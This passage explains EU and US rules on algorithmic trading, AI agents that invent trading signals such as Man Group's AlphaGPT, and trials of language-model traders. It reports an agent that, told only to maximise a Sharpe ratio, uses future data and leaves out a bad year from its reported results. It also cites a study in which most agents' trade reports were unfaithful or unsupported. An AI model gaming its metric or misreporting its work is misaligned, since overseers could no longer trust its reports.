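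Once the program is running, the European Commission's regulation requires both the trader in charge and an independent risk function to monitor it in real time for signs of disorderly trading. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA says the head of the trading desk is not independent enough to serve as the risk function, and that an IT department lacks the powers and tools to challenge a trader. Knight had relied mainly on its technology team.

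Article 12 of the European Commission's regulation requires firms to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every venue to which they are connected. To stop only one program, a firm needs good records of which orders came from it.

Each year, the firm must also assess its algorithms, controls and compliance with the rules. The risk management function writes a report on the assessment, internal auditors (if the firm has any) check it, and senior management approves it.

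In a 2020 project, the AFM checked how firms applied these rules. AFM's *Algorithmic trading* (2021) reports that compliance staff at most of the proprietary trading firms could either use the kill switch or contact someone who could. The AFM added that having a kill switch was not enough. It also found weaknesses in testing. To show that an algorithm would not contribute to disorderly trading, some firms checked that the exchange processed its messages properly. Knight's algorithm would probably have passed such a test, because exchanges processed millions of its unwanted orders.

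### Hard limits and soft warnings

A 2022 flash crash in the Nordic countries, when share prices plunged briefly, led ESMA and national regulators to examine firms' checks on outgoing orders. They found that most firms had such checks, but practices differed and were not always robust. ESMA published its briefing in February 2026 partly in response. ESMA (2026) said in its announcement that the briefing is not binding, though it interprets binding rules.

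The briefing distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. A hard block stops an order that exceeds a limit, and a trader must not be able to override it alone or with only a colleague's consent. Changing the limit requires a thorough review involving risk management and compliance. A soft block is an earlier warning that a trader may override. For XYZ, the firm might set a soft block at €800,000 and a hard block at €1 million.

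ESMA also expects firms to check the running total when a program splits an order. Suppose XYZ's execution program should send ten orders of 2,000 shares but gets stuck in a loop and tries to send an eleventh. That order is no larger than the others, so a limit on individual orders would let it through, but a limit on the total would stop it. Knight lacked this kind of protection in SMARS.

Tight limits can also block good trades. If XYZ's price doubles after a takeover offer, a limit based on yesterday's price may stop the firm from selling its shares. ESMA therefore lets firms choose their own limits, taking volatility and liquidity into account, and encourages them to update the limits as conditions change. People must decide in advance how quickly the limits may move. If the limits widen automatically whenever volatility rises, they may be loosest when a faulty program is moving the price.

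### Approval doesn't take a firm outside the rules

ESMA considers a firm to be doing algorithmic trading if a program determines the timing, price, size or another parameter of its orders, even if a person then approves each one.

A program that only tells a trader about an opportunity falls outside the definition, as long as the firm doesn't use an algorithm to carry out the trade. This exception could apply if the XYZ model displays "buy" on a screen and a trader chooses the size and price and enters the order by hand. But if the trader passes the order to a program that splits it into ten pieces, the firm is trading algorithmically.

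ESMA's examples of algorithmic trading also include machine-learning strategies that influence decisions without sending orders themselves. A firm would therefore struggle to argue that the rules do not cover an unsupervised regime model whose volatility estimate affects the size of its trades.

The testing rules are narrower, because the European Commission's regulation excludes algorithms that only make investment decisions, when people execute the orders by hand. A model could therefore choose every share a fund buys without undergoing the compulsory tests. The exclusion makes sense for preventing a sudden flood of orders, since people can't type millions of them, but it does little to protect investors from a bad model.

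### When does retraining require a new test?

The rules require firms to retest an algorithm after a substantial change, and retraining a learned component may count as one. ESMA lists retraining among the changes that should lead firms to consider new tests. It also warns that many small updates can add up to a large one.

Suppose the firm refits the XYZ model every week and retests it only if a coefficient changes by more than 5%. If the coefficient on imbalance starts at 0.10% and grows by 2% a week, no update triggers a test. After a year it has reached 0.28%, nearly three times its original value. The firm can avoid this by comparing each version with the last one it tested instead of with last week's. The third update would then trigger a test.

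Coefficients can be a poor guide to a model's behaviour when its features are nearly identical. For a neural network, it would make more sense to compare the old and new versions' trades on the same past order books. ESMA leaves such details to each firm, so two firms with the same model could reasonably disagree about whether an update needs a full test.

A firm that retrains its model every night would struggle if a manager had to read a full report each morning. Instead, the manager could approve the retraining procedure, and the firm's system could automatically reject any new version that fails fixed tests. This would let the manager decide which updates are acceptable without examining each one. ESMA says that firms must record and approve all material changes, so the firm should define clearly when an automatic update counts as material.

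### Is trading "high-risk" under the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act does not currently list algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, according to ESMA. A firm therefore doesn't have to put its trading model through the assessments the act requires for high-risk systems. That could change, because the list is reviewed annually.

Other parts of the act may still apply. If a trading system interacts directly with members of the public, for example through a chatbot that takes investors' instructions, the firm may have transparency duties towards them. The XYZ model, which only exchanges data with other programs, would not trigger those duties. "High-risk" is a legal category here and is a poor guide to how much money a system could lose.

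### What American law requires

The most relevant American rule is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. The SEC brought its first enforcement case under the rule against Knight. The rule applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to exchanges, whether they trade for customers or with their own money.

Under the rule, as the SEC summarises it in the Knight order, such a firm must have controls that prevent erroneous orders and orders beyond preset credit or capital limits. It must document these controls and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the incident. In an error that nobody noticed, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls did comply.

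When a hedge fund sends its orders through a broker, the broker applies these limits. They can block an enormous order, but they don't check whether the fund's model makes sensible investments. The case against Two Sigma was instead based on an investment adviser's fiduciary duty to act in its clients' interests. The SEC could therefore penalise the firm for poor control of its models even though the case involved no flood of orders like Knight's.

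### Understanding a system or being able to stop it

None of these rules requires a person to approve each trade. Some cover what people must know about the system, and others cover how they can limit or stop it. The table lists the main duties separately.

| Duty | What it concerns | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance staff generally understand how the algorithms work | Understanding | EU law |
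| Other staff have enough technical knowledge of the systems and strategies | Understanding | EU law |
| The firm can explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions | Understanding | ESMA guidance |
| The firm tests algorithms before launch and after substantial changes | Behaviour | EU law |
| Traders and risk staff monitor trading in real time | Both | EU law |
| The firm sets limits and can block orders that exceed them | Power to stop | EU law |
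| The firm can cancel all its open orders | Power to stop | EU law |
| Brokers block erroneous orders and orders beyond capital limits | Power to stop | US law |

The EU's requirements for understanding a trading system are fairly modest. A compliance officer who knows that the XYZ model uses order-book data to forecast the next hour's return, and who knows its limits and how to stop it, would probably have the required "general understanding" even if they couldn't say why it forecast 0.10% this morning. The regulation also requires risk and compliance staff to have enough authority to challenge traders when trading becomes disorderly.

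ESMA derives a stricter expectation from the same provision. It says that trading algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain adequately how AI affects their decisions. Whether "general understanding" requires explainability is debatable, because people can understand what a neural network receives, what it predicts and how its output affects orders without being able to explain an individual prediction. A firm could reasonably claim that this knowledge satisfies the regulation, but a strict supervisor could ask for more.

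In *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (2026), the Dutch regulator, the AFM, asks firms to make sure that their algorithms and strategies are explainable and auditable, do not behave in unintended ways and have clear lines of accountability. Most of the high-frequency firms that the AFM interviewed in 2022 took a different view and were content to judge an algorithm by its orders.

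Firms no longer have to send the AFM interim notifications about their algorithmic trading, but they must still notify it when they start or stop such trading on a Dutch trading venue. In April 2026, the AFM said it would ask some firms for their annual validation reports in the third quarter. According to TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight* (2026), firms should be ready to show where they use AI in their trading systems.

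## Can software take over the design choices as well?

Software can now invent trading strategies as well as run them. Automatic tuning tries settings from a list that people wrote, but newer programs propose a strategy, write the code, test it on past data and evaluate the result. People still decide what the software should look for and how good a result must be. Deciding how good a result must be gets harder as the software tries more ideas.

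What follows rests mainly on firms' statements and on public trading experiments, nearly all from 2025 and 2026.

### Breeding formulas

Genetic programming is the older method. It searches for formulas that rank shares, such as "the 20-day change in trading volume minus the 5-day change in price". The search runs like this:

1. The program writes a few hundred random formulas.
2. It scores each one on past data, for example by the Sharpe ratio of a portfolio that buys the top-ranked shares.
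3. It drops the formulas with the worst scores.
4. It makes new formulas from the rest, either by a small change (10 days instead of 20) or by swapping parts between two of them.
5. It goes back to step 2, until the scores stop improving or the time runs out.

The number of candidate formulas grows very fast. Ten kinds of data and five time windows give 50 possible changes. Combining just two changes with one of four arithmetic operations, as in the formula above, already gives 50 × 4 × 50 = 10,000 candidates.

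People choose the data, the operations and the score, but the program usually comes up with the winning formula. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Formulaic Alpha Discovery*, write that the weak point of all such searches is that a formula's observed score is its true value plus noise. A formula can therefore survive because it is good or because it was lucky, and the program then breeds new formulas from both kinds.

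### AlphaGPT, step by step

Language models widen the search, because they can suggest ideas from outside a fixed list of formulas. The best-documented system at a large firm is AlphaGPT, which belongs to Man Numeric, the quantitative share-trading unit of Man Group. Bloomberg's *Man Group Says Agentic AI Is Now Devising Quant Trading Signals* (2025) made it public in July 2025. (It is separate from the academic system that Wang, Yuan and colleagues describe in *Alpha-GPT*, in which a person and a language model develop signals together.)

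According to AI Street's newsletter summary of Man's own article, the system consists of an idea generator, a code implementer and an evaluator. Ziang Fang, a senior portfolio manager at Man Numeric, explained the human role in AI Street's *Inside Man Group's AlphaGPT*.

| Stage | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Proposes a signal and states why it should work | Supply the firm's context and research rules |
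| Code | Writes the signal in Python | Inspect the code line by line before the firm uses it |
| Test | Runs the backtest | Forbid changes to the hypothesis once testing starts |
| Judgement | Checks significance, risk and economic sense | Set the thresholds and approve the signal in committee |

Once a signal goes live, monitoring tools compare its results with the research and with the decay that Man expected.

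The interview's introduction describes AlphaGPT as proposing, coding and backtesting signals before any person sees the output, while Fang says that people stay involved throughout and "review every step". These accounts can both be true if people review the steps afterwards. But a reviewer who sees only the finished work can't stop the software from spending a week on a bad line of ideas, and can't see every failed attempt unless the software recorded them all.

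Hedgeweek's *Man Group deploys agentic AI for quant signal discovery* reports that the firm had approved several dozen of AlphaGPT's signals for live trading by July 2025. That number means little without knowing how many ideas the software tried. In WatersTechnology's *Man Group sees alpha-generating strategies from agentic AI*, Man's chief technology officer, Gary Collier, says that human committees vet the agents' strategies and that there is no straight-through process. So the software now does much of the work of inventing signals, but people can still reject them.

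Fang and Chris Taylor, a partner at a London trading firm, disagree about whether the ideas are any good. Fang says that when Man had the model redo research on datasets its staff had already analysed, it found ideas they hadn't considered. In Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds*, Taylor says he thinks agents are poor at generating ideas because the text they learned from contains an enormous amount of bad research on trading signals and little or no good research. They may be describing the same output, since an idea can be new to one firm and stale everywhere else. Only live trading results would show whether the ideas are valuable. Both also have a commercial interest in the question, because Fang has funds to sell and Taylor's firm depends on ideas from people.

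### Why more search needs stricter proof

A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio will be above or below zero by luck. If yearly returns are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, their average over T years has a standard error of σ / √T. Dividing by σ turns the average return into a Sharpe ratio, so the standard error of the measured ratio is about

1 / √T

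With five years of data that is 1 / √5 = 0.447.

Now let a program test N worthless strategies that have nothing to do with one another, and keep the best. If their measured ratios follow a normal distribution, the best one lies on average about this many standard errors above zero:

(1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(N × e))

Here z(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p, γ is Euler's constant (0.577) and e is 2.718. The first z is the level that only one draw in N exceeds, and the second adjusts for the best draw often landing well beyond that level.

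For 100 strategies, this gives 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 = 2.53 standard errors, and 2.53 × 0.447 is a Sharpe ratio of about 1.1. For 10,000 strategies, it gives 0.423 × 3.72 + 0.577 × 3.96 = 3.86 standard errors, or a ratio of about 1.7. Most investors would be pleased with a ratio of 1.1 from a real strategy, but here it arises purely by chance.

| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best ratio | Chance that the best reaches 1.5 | Ratio the best exceeds only 5% of the time |
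|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.04% | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 4% | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.7 | 98% | 2.0 |

The usual correction, the deflated Sharpe ratio, measures a result from the expected best instead of from zero. A ratio of 1.5 from a single test is 3.4 standard errors above zero. If it was the best of 100, it is only (1.5 − 1.13) / 0.447 = 0.8 standard errors above what luck would produce, and if it was the best of 10,000, it is half a standard error below. (The full version also allows for returns that are lopsided or prone to extremes.)

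This weakens one of Man's assurances. Fang says that AlphaGPT's signals pass "the same evaluation thresholds required for human-generated research". If a researcher tries 100 ideas and a machine tries 10,000, the same threshold is a much weaker test for the machine. Man warns in its article that more testing raises the odds of bogus signals, and lists validation checks and human review as safeguards.

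Fang's ban on reversing a signal after the test also makes sense in these terms. A worthless signal has an expected ratio of zero. If the researcher reverses it whenever the result is negative, every result becomes positive, and the expected ratio over five years rises to about 0.36.

### Counting the attempts

The correction depends on the number of attempts, and nobody knows what number to use because many formulas are near-copies of each other. "Volume change plus price change" is the same as "price change plus volume change", and a 19-day window behaves almost like a 20-day one. Yu and colleagues note that formulas that look different often produce practically the same signal. So 10,000 formulas might amount to only a few hundred independent attempts, and correcting for 10,000 would be too strict.

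But some attempts don't appear in any log. A language model's training data includes strategies that became known because they had done well on past data. When the model suggests one of these first, the firm records a single attempt, even though thousands of people have already searched much the same data.

An agent may also hide attempts if people give it the wrong goal. Kinlay's *Agentic Workflows for Alpha Research* describes what can happen when someone tells an agent only to maximise the Sharpe ratio on a dataset. The agent may mistakenly use a feature that contains tomorrow's data, and report results for a period that happens to omit the strategy's bad year. No malice is involved, since the instruction did not mention held-out data or a plausible reason for the profit.

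Longer histories help. Antoine Forterre, Man's chief operating officer, says in FIA's *Man Group's Forterre* (2026) that the firm's agents search 40 years of data. Over 40 years, the standard error falls to 0.16 and the best result from 10,000 worthless strategies falls to about 0.6, though much of that record comes from older market conditions.

A strict threshold also rejects good strategies. Suppose a firm tests 10,000 independent candidates on five years of data, and 100 have a true ratio of 1 while the rest are worthless. A threshold of 1.1 would let through about 41 good strategies and 69 worthless ones. A threshold of 2 would stop practically every worthless one, but would let through only about one of the good ones. Which threshold is better depends on how much a bad strategy costs and how easily the firm can drop it later, so a program can't choose between them from the backtests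 alone.

Correcting for multiple tests doesn't catch every problem. Taylor says features developed with AI often improve a strategy in simulation but add much less in live trading, even when researchers make this correction and avoid hindsight. The correction accounts for luck, but researchers need different checks for a cost model that is too optimistic or a market that has changed.

### When language models trade by themselves

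Several public trials have removed the committee altogether and let language models pick the trades. The best known is Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1. Its first season started on 18 October 2025 and gave six models $10,000 of real money each. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, while the other four lost between 42% and 59%. Together the six lost about 30%. (Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* puts the worst loss, GPT-5's, at more than 62%.)

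A later round used American technology shares. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes four contests among eight models, with different instructions in each. The University of Hong Kong's business school ran a currency test with ten models and reported the results in *Testing AI in the Real World*.

The largest trials come from DX Research Group, a company that runs platforms for trading agents. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports on two of them. In DX Terminal Pro, 3,505 agents traded cryptocurrency tokens with their users' money. In the later DXAP, users built agents that traded mostly with simulated money at live prices. Wang (2026) instead replayed three periods of the American stock market in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*.

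| Trial | Money | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first season | $10,000 real money per model | 17 days | 2 of 6 models in profit |
| Alpha Arena, US shares | $10,000 per model and contest | Two weeks | 6 of 32 results in profit, a third of the capital lost |
| Hong Kong currency test | Live market | Six weeks | From almost +10% (Qwen) to −15.1% (DeepSeek) |
| DX Terminal Pro | Real cryptocurrency | 21 days | 16.2% of accounts in profit |
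| DXAP | Mostly simulated | 69 days | 15% of agents in profit in the last week, against 53% of comparable human traders |
| Wang's replays | Simulated | 217 to 253 trading days each | 91 runs, none with significant skill |

Winning one of the short contests is almost no evidence of skill. Suppose six traders with no skill make leveraged bets with an annual volatility of 80%. Over 17 days, each trader's return would have a standard deviation of about 17%, and the best of the six would gain 22% on average. Qwen won with a gain of 22.3%. It also came first in the later Hong Kong test, which is slightly better evidence, but Grok 4.20 had the best result in Alpha Arena's share contests.

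Wang measured this noise directly. Two runs of the same model that differed only in the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

The losers' results are a bit more informative, because trading too often loses money in a predictable way. Grok made 158 trades in the contest it won, while Qwen made 1,418. If each trade were worth $1,000 and cost 0.05%, Qwen would have paid $709 in two weeks, or 7% of its capital. DX Terminal Pro charged 2.3% for every swap, so its poor results reflect the fees as much as the agents.

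Wang's replays are the most careful of these tests and use the newest models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. They separate "beta", the return from holding a rising market or a popular style of share, from "alpha", the return that remains. Beta accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. Agents bought the shares with the most positive news, but in tests with two of the models they earned just as much without headlines. A simple trend-following rule made more money than every agent.

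Replays can also mislead. Without any data, GPT-5.6 Luna could recall how individual shares had moved in 2022, and its guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the real order. Wang therefore also ran each period with the names and dates hidden. The timing of news matters as much. A rule that traded on earnings headlines seemed to earn 0.32% per trade when the test matched news to prices by date. When the test used the minute of publication instead, the rule lost 0.07% per trade, because many headlines had come out after the market closed.

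The lack of significant alpha in a year of data doesn't rule out alpha, since a strategy would need a Sharpe ratio of about 2 to be distinguishable from luck in that time. In Wang's second check, which is more informative, the agents' individual decisions did no better than picking a random share from the same industry on the same day. However, all six were small or mid-size models, so their developers' strongest models might do better.

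Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 trading arenas for AI agents and found that the median model made money in only two. He told Business Standard that the same agents should perform better inside a top hedge fund, with its private research and better execution. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, says that language models "can't really make money by themselves" and need a sophisticated system around them, though he has a commercial interest in that conclusion because he is building a business that helps people make trading agents. Public results may also be skewed because, as the former Coatue data scientist Alexander Izydorczyk points out, anyone whose agent works has good reason to keep quiet.

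### The settings behind the agents

Even in these trials, people made many of the decisions. DXAP's users set five sliders, including risk and frequency, and could add instructions in their own words. Each step on the risk slider raised an agent's leverage (the size of its position relative to its collateral) by 0.425 on average. When users specified a leverage in their instructions, agents followed it closely. Market volatility had no measurable effect on leverage, although a sensible trader would consider it first.

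The slider settings also strongly affected which agents were liquidated. An exchange liquidates a position, or closes it by force, when losses have nearly used up the collateral. Trend-following agents with the frequency slider at its maximum held only about 11% of the positions but had 128 of the 205 liquidations. Trend-following agents with lower settings made 411 trades and had no liquidations.

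One important design choice was probably an accident of layout. The agents saw a list of the three instruments that had risen most, and they picked the third about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was just as attractive but not on the list. The decision to show three rows therefore influenced thousands of trades.

People can deliberately change how an agent trades by changing its instructions. In Wang's replays, one added sentence telling a GPT-5.6 Luna agent to hold 30% cash in uncertain markets cut the share of its portfolio in stocks by 30 percentage points, in all six pairs of runs. Wang concludes that agents are useful for carrying out rules, and that people should supply the reason to expect a profit.

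### What firms say they hand over

Professional firms describe dividing the work so that agents do the research and people make the decisions. Hedgeweek's *Magnetar to launch AI-powered hedge fund with bots replacing analyst teams* reports on a fund that Magnetar, an $18 billion American manager, planned to launch in late 2026. Hundreds of bots would find ideas, analyse companies and make recommendations. Human portfolio managers would remain responsible for investment decisions and executing trades, while much of the staff would oversee and refine the AI instead of studying companies. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the fund, which had not yet opened.

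In October 2026, executives from three larger firms spoke at a conference in New York. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* gives their positions:

- **Citadel.** Some investment teams have built AI versions of themselves that do independent research. The firm encourages teams that study companies to use AI to challenge their ideas and prepare for meetings, but not to form the investment case.
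- **Bridgewater.** The firm is spreading its AI research methods across the organisation. A partner called the security risk from autonomous agents an unresolved challenge.
- **Man Group.** Its chief investment officer, Greg Bond, warned against "cognitive surrender", in which employees come to depend on what the AI produces.

At least one newcomer goes further. Inshorts' *Instacart Co-founder Mehta deploys thousands of AI bots to make investment bets* describes Abundance, a hedge fund whose bots pick shares and execute trades, with "a degree of human involvement for now". Some firms give software a much smaller role. Pictet Asset Management, for example, considers language models ill suited to predicting share returns and uses them for commentaries, code and gathering research material.

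These are company statements or reports of them, and well-known firms may not be typical of the rest. In the AFM's survey from the first half of 2025, 253 of 323 Dutch firms (78%) did not plan to introduce AI agents within 12 months, and 89% had no formal policy for them. Much of this is because almost half of those firms neither used any AI nor planned to within a year. Employees may also be using AI more than formal plans suggest, since at 73% of the firms everyone could freely use public generative AI tools.

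The Dutch figures are now dated. The British survey of October 2026 found 80% adoption of agents, which probably reflects real growth since the Dutch figures were collected, though part of the difference comes from the British survey's wider sample. Few firms in that survey expected agents to execute trades, which fits the division of labour that Magnetar and Citadel describe.

### Does judgement move up, or become a formality?

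One reading is that people are giving up the details but keeping control of the goals, the limits and the standard of proof, which matter more. In Kinlay's own research pipeline, for example, a person decides whether an idea deserves computing time, and later whether the tests are convincing. The software does everything in between without supervision, but it can't change the test criteria, move the threshold or promote its own results. The calculation above supports this reading, because a person has to choose the threshold and can't get the answer from a backtest. The trials support it too, since a slider or a single sentence changed the agents' behaviour more than anything else the researchers measured.

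People can have that kind of control without understanding it, though. DXAP's users chose the frequency setting, but probably few knew they were also choosing the risk of liquidation.

Approval may instead become a formality once the software produces more than people can check. Bloomberg's *Fleet of AI Bots Will Supercharge Hedge Fund Power, Nettimi Says* (2026) quotes the hedge fund founder Divya Nettimi, who imagines an analyst with a fleet of agents covering 200 shares instead of 20. In a 40-hour week, that cuts the time for each share from two hours to 12 minutes. Firms can have software filter the output first, but then the filter makes most of the decisions, and the analyst sees only what it lets through.

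Twelve minutes might be enough if the agents' reports were reliable. *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models that traded Chinese shares in real time, checking whether each trade was faithfully reported, supported by the available evidence and consistent with the account. Of 1,070 trading points, 73% failed in at least one way, most often for lack of evidence, and even the best model failed at 52% of its points. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary would miss many of these failures.

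Asking the agent for more explanation doesn't necessarily help. Barton and colleagues asked agents to calculate, before each trade, how far the price could move before liquidation. Agents that stated the figure took positions of the same size as before, and were liquidated more often than those that didn't (5.8% against 1.2%), apparently because the more aggressive agents were the ones stating it. The researchers concluded that the limit has to be built into the program that handles the orders.

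Reviewers may also find it harder to notice a shared mistake. McCombs School of Business warns that dozens of funds building on the same two or three language models will end up in the same positions. On a smaller scale, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts in DX Terminal Pro, where every agent ran on one model, bought the same token within an hour. Someone approving just one of those purchases might have found it reasonable.

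The first reading describes how firms have set up their controls, and the second how those controls could fail under load. Rejection rates won't show which is happening at a given firm, because a committee that rejects fewer ideas may have become careless or may be getting better ones. A firm could find out by slipping flawed strategies into the queue, such as one that uses profit figures before they are published, and recording how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 18 out of 20 when they review ten ideas a week, but only eight out of 20 when they review a hundred, the committee's approval has become a formality at the higher volume.
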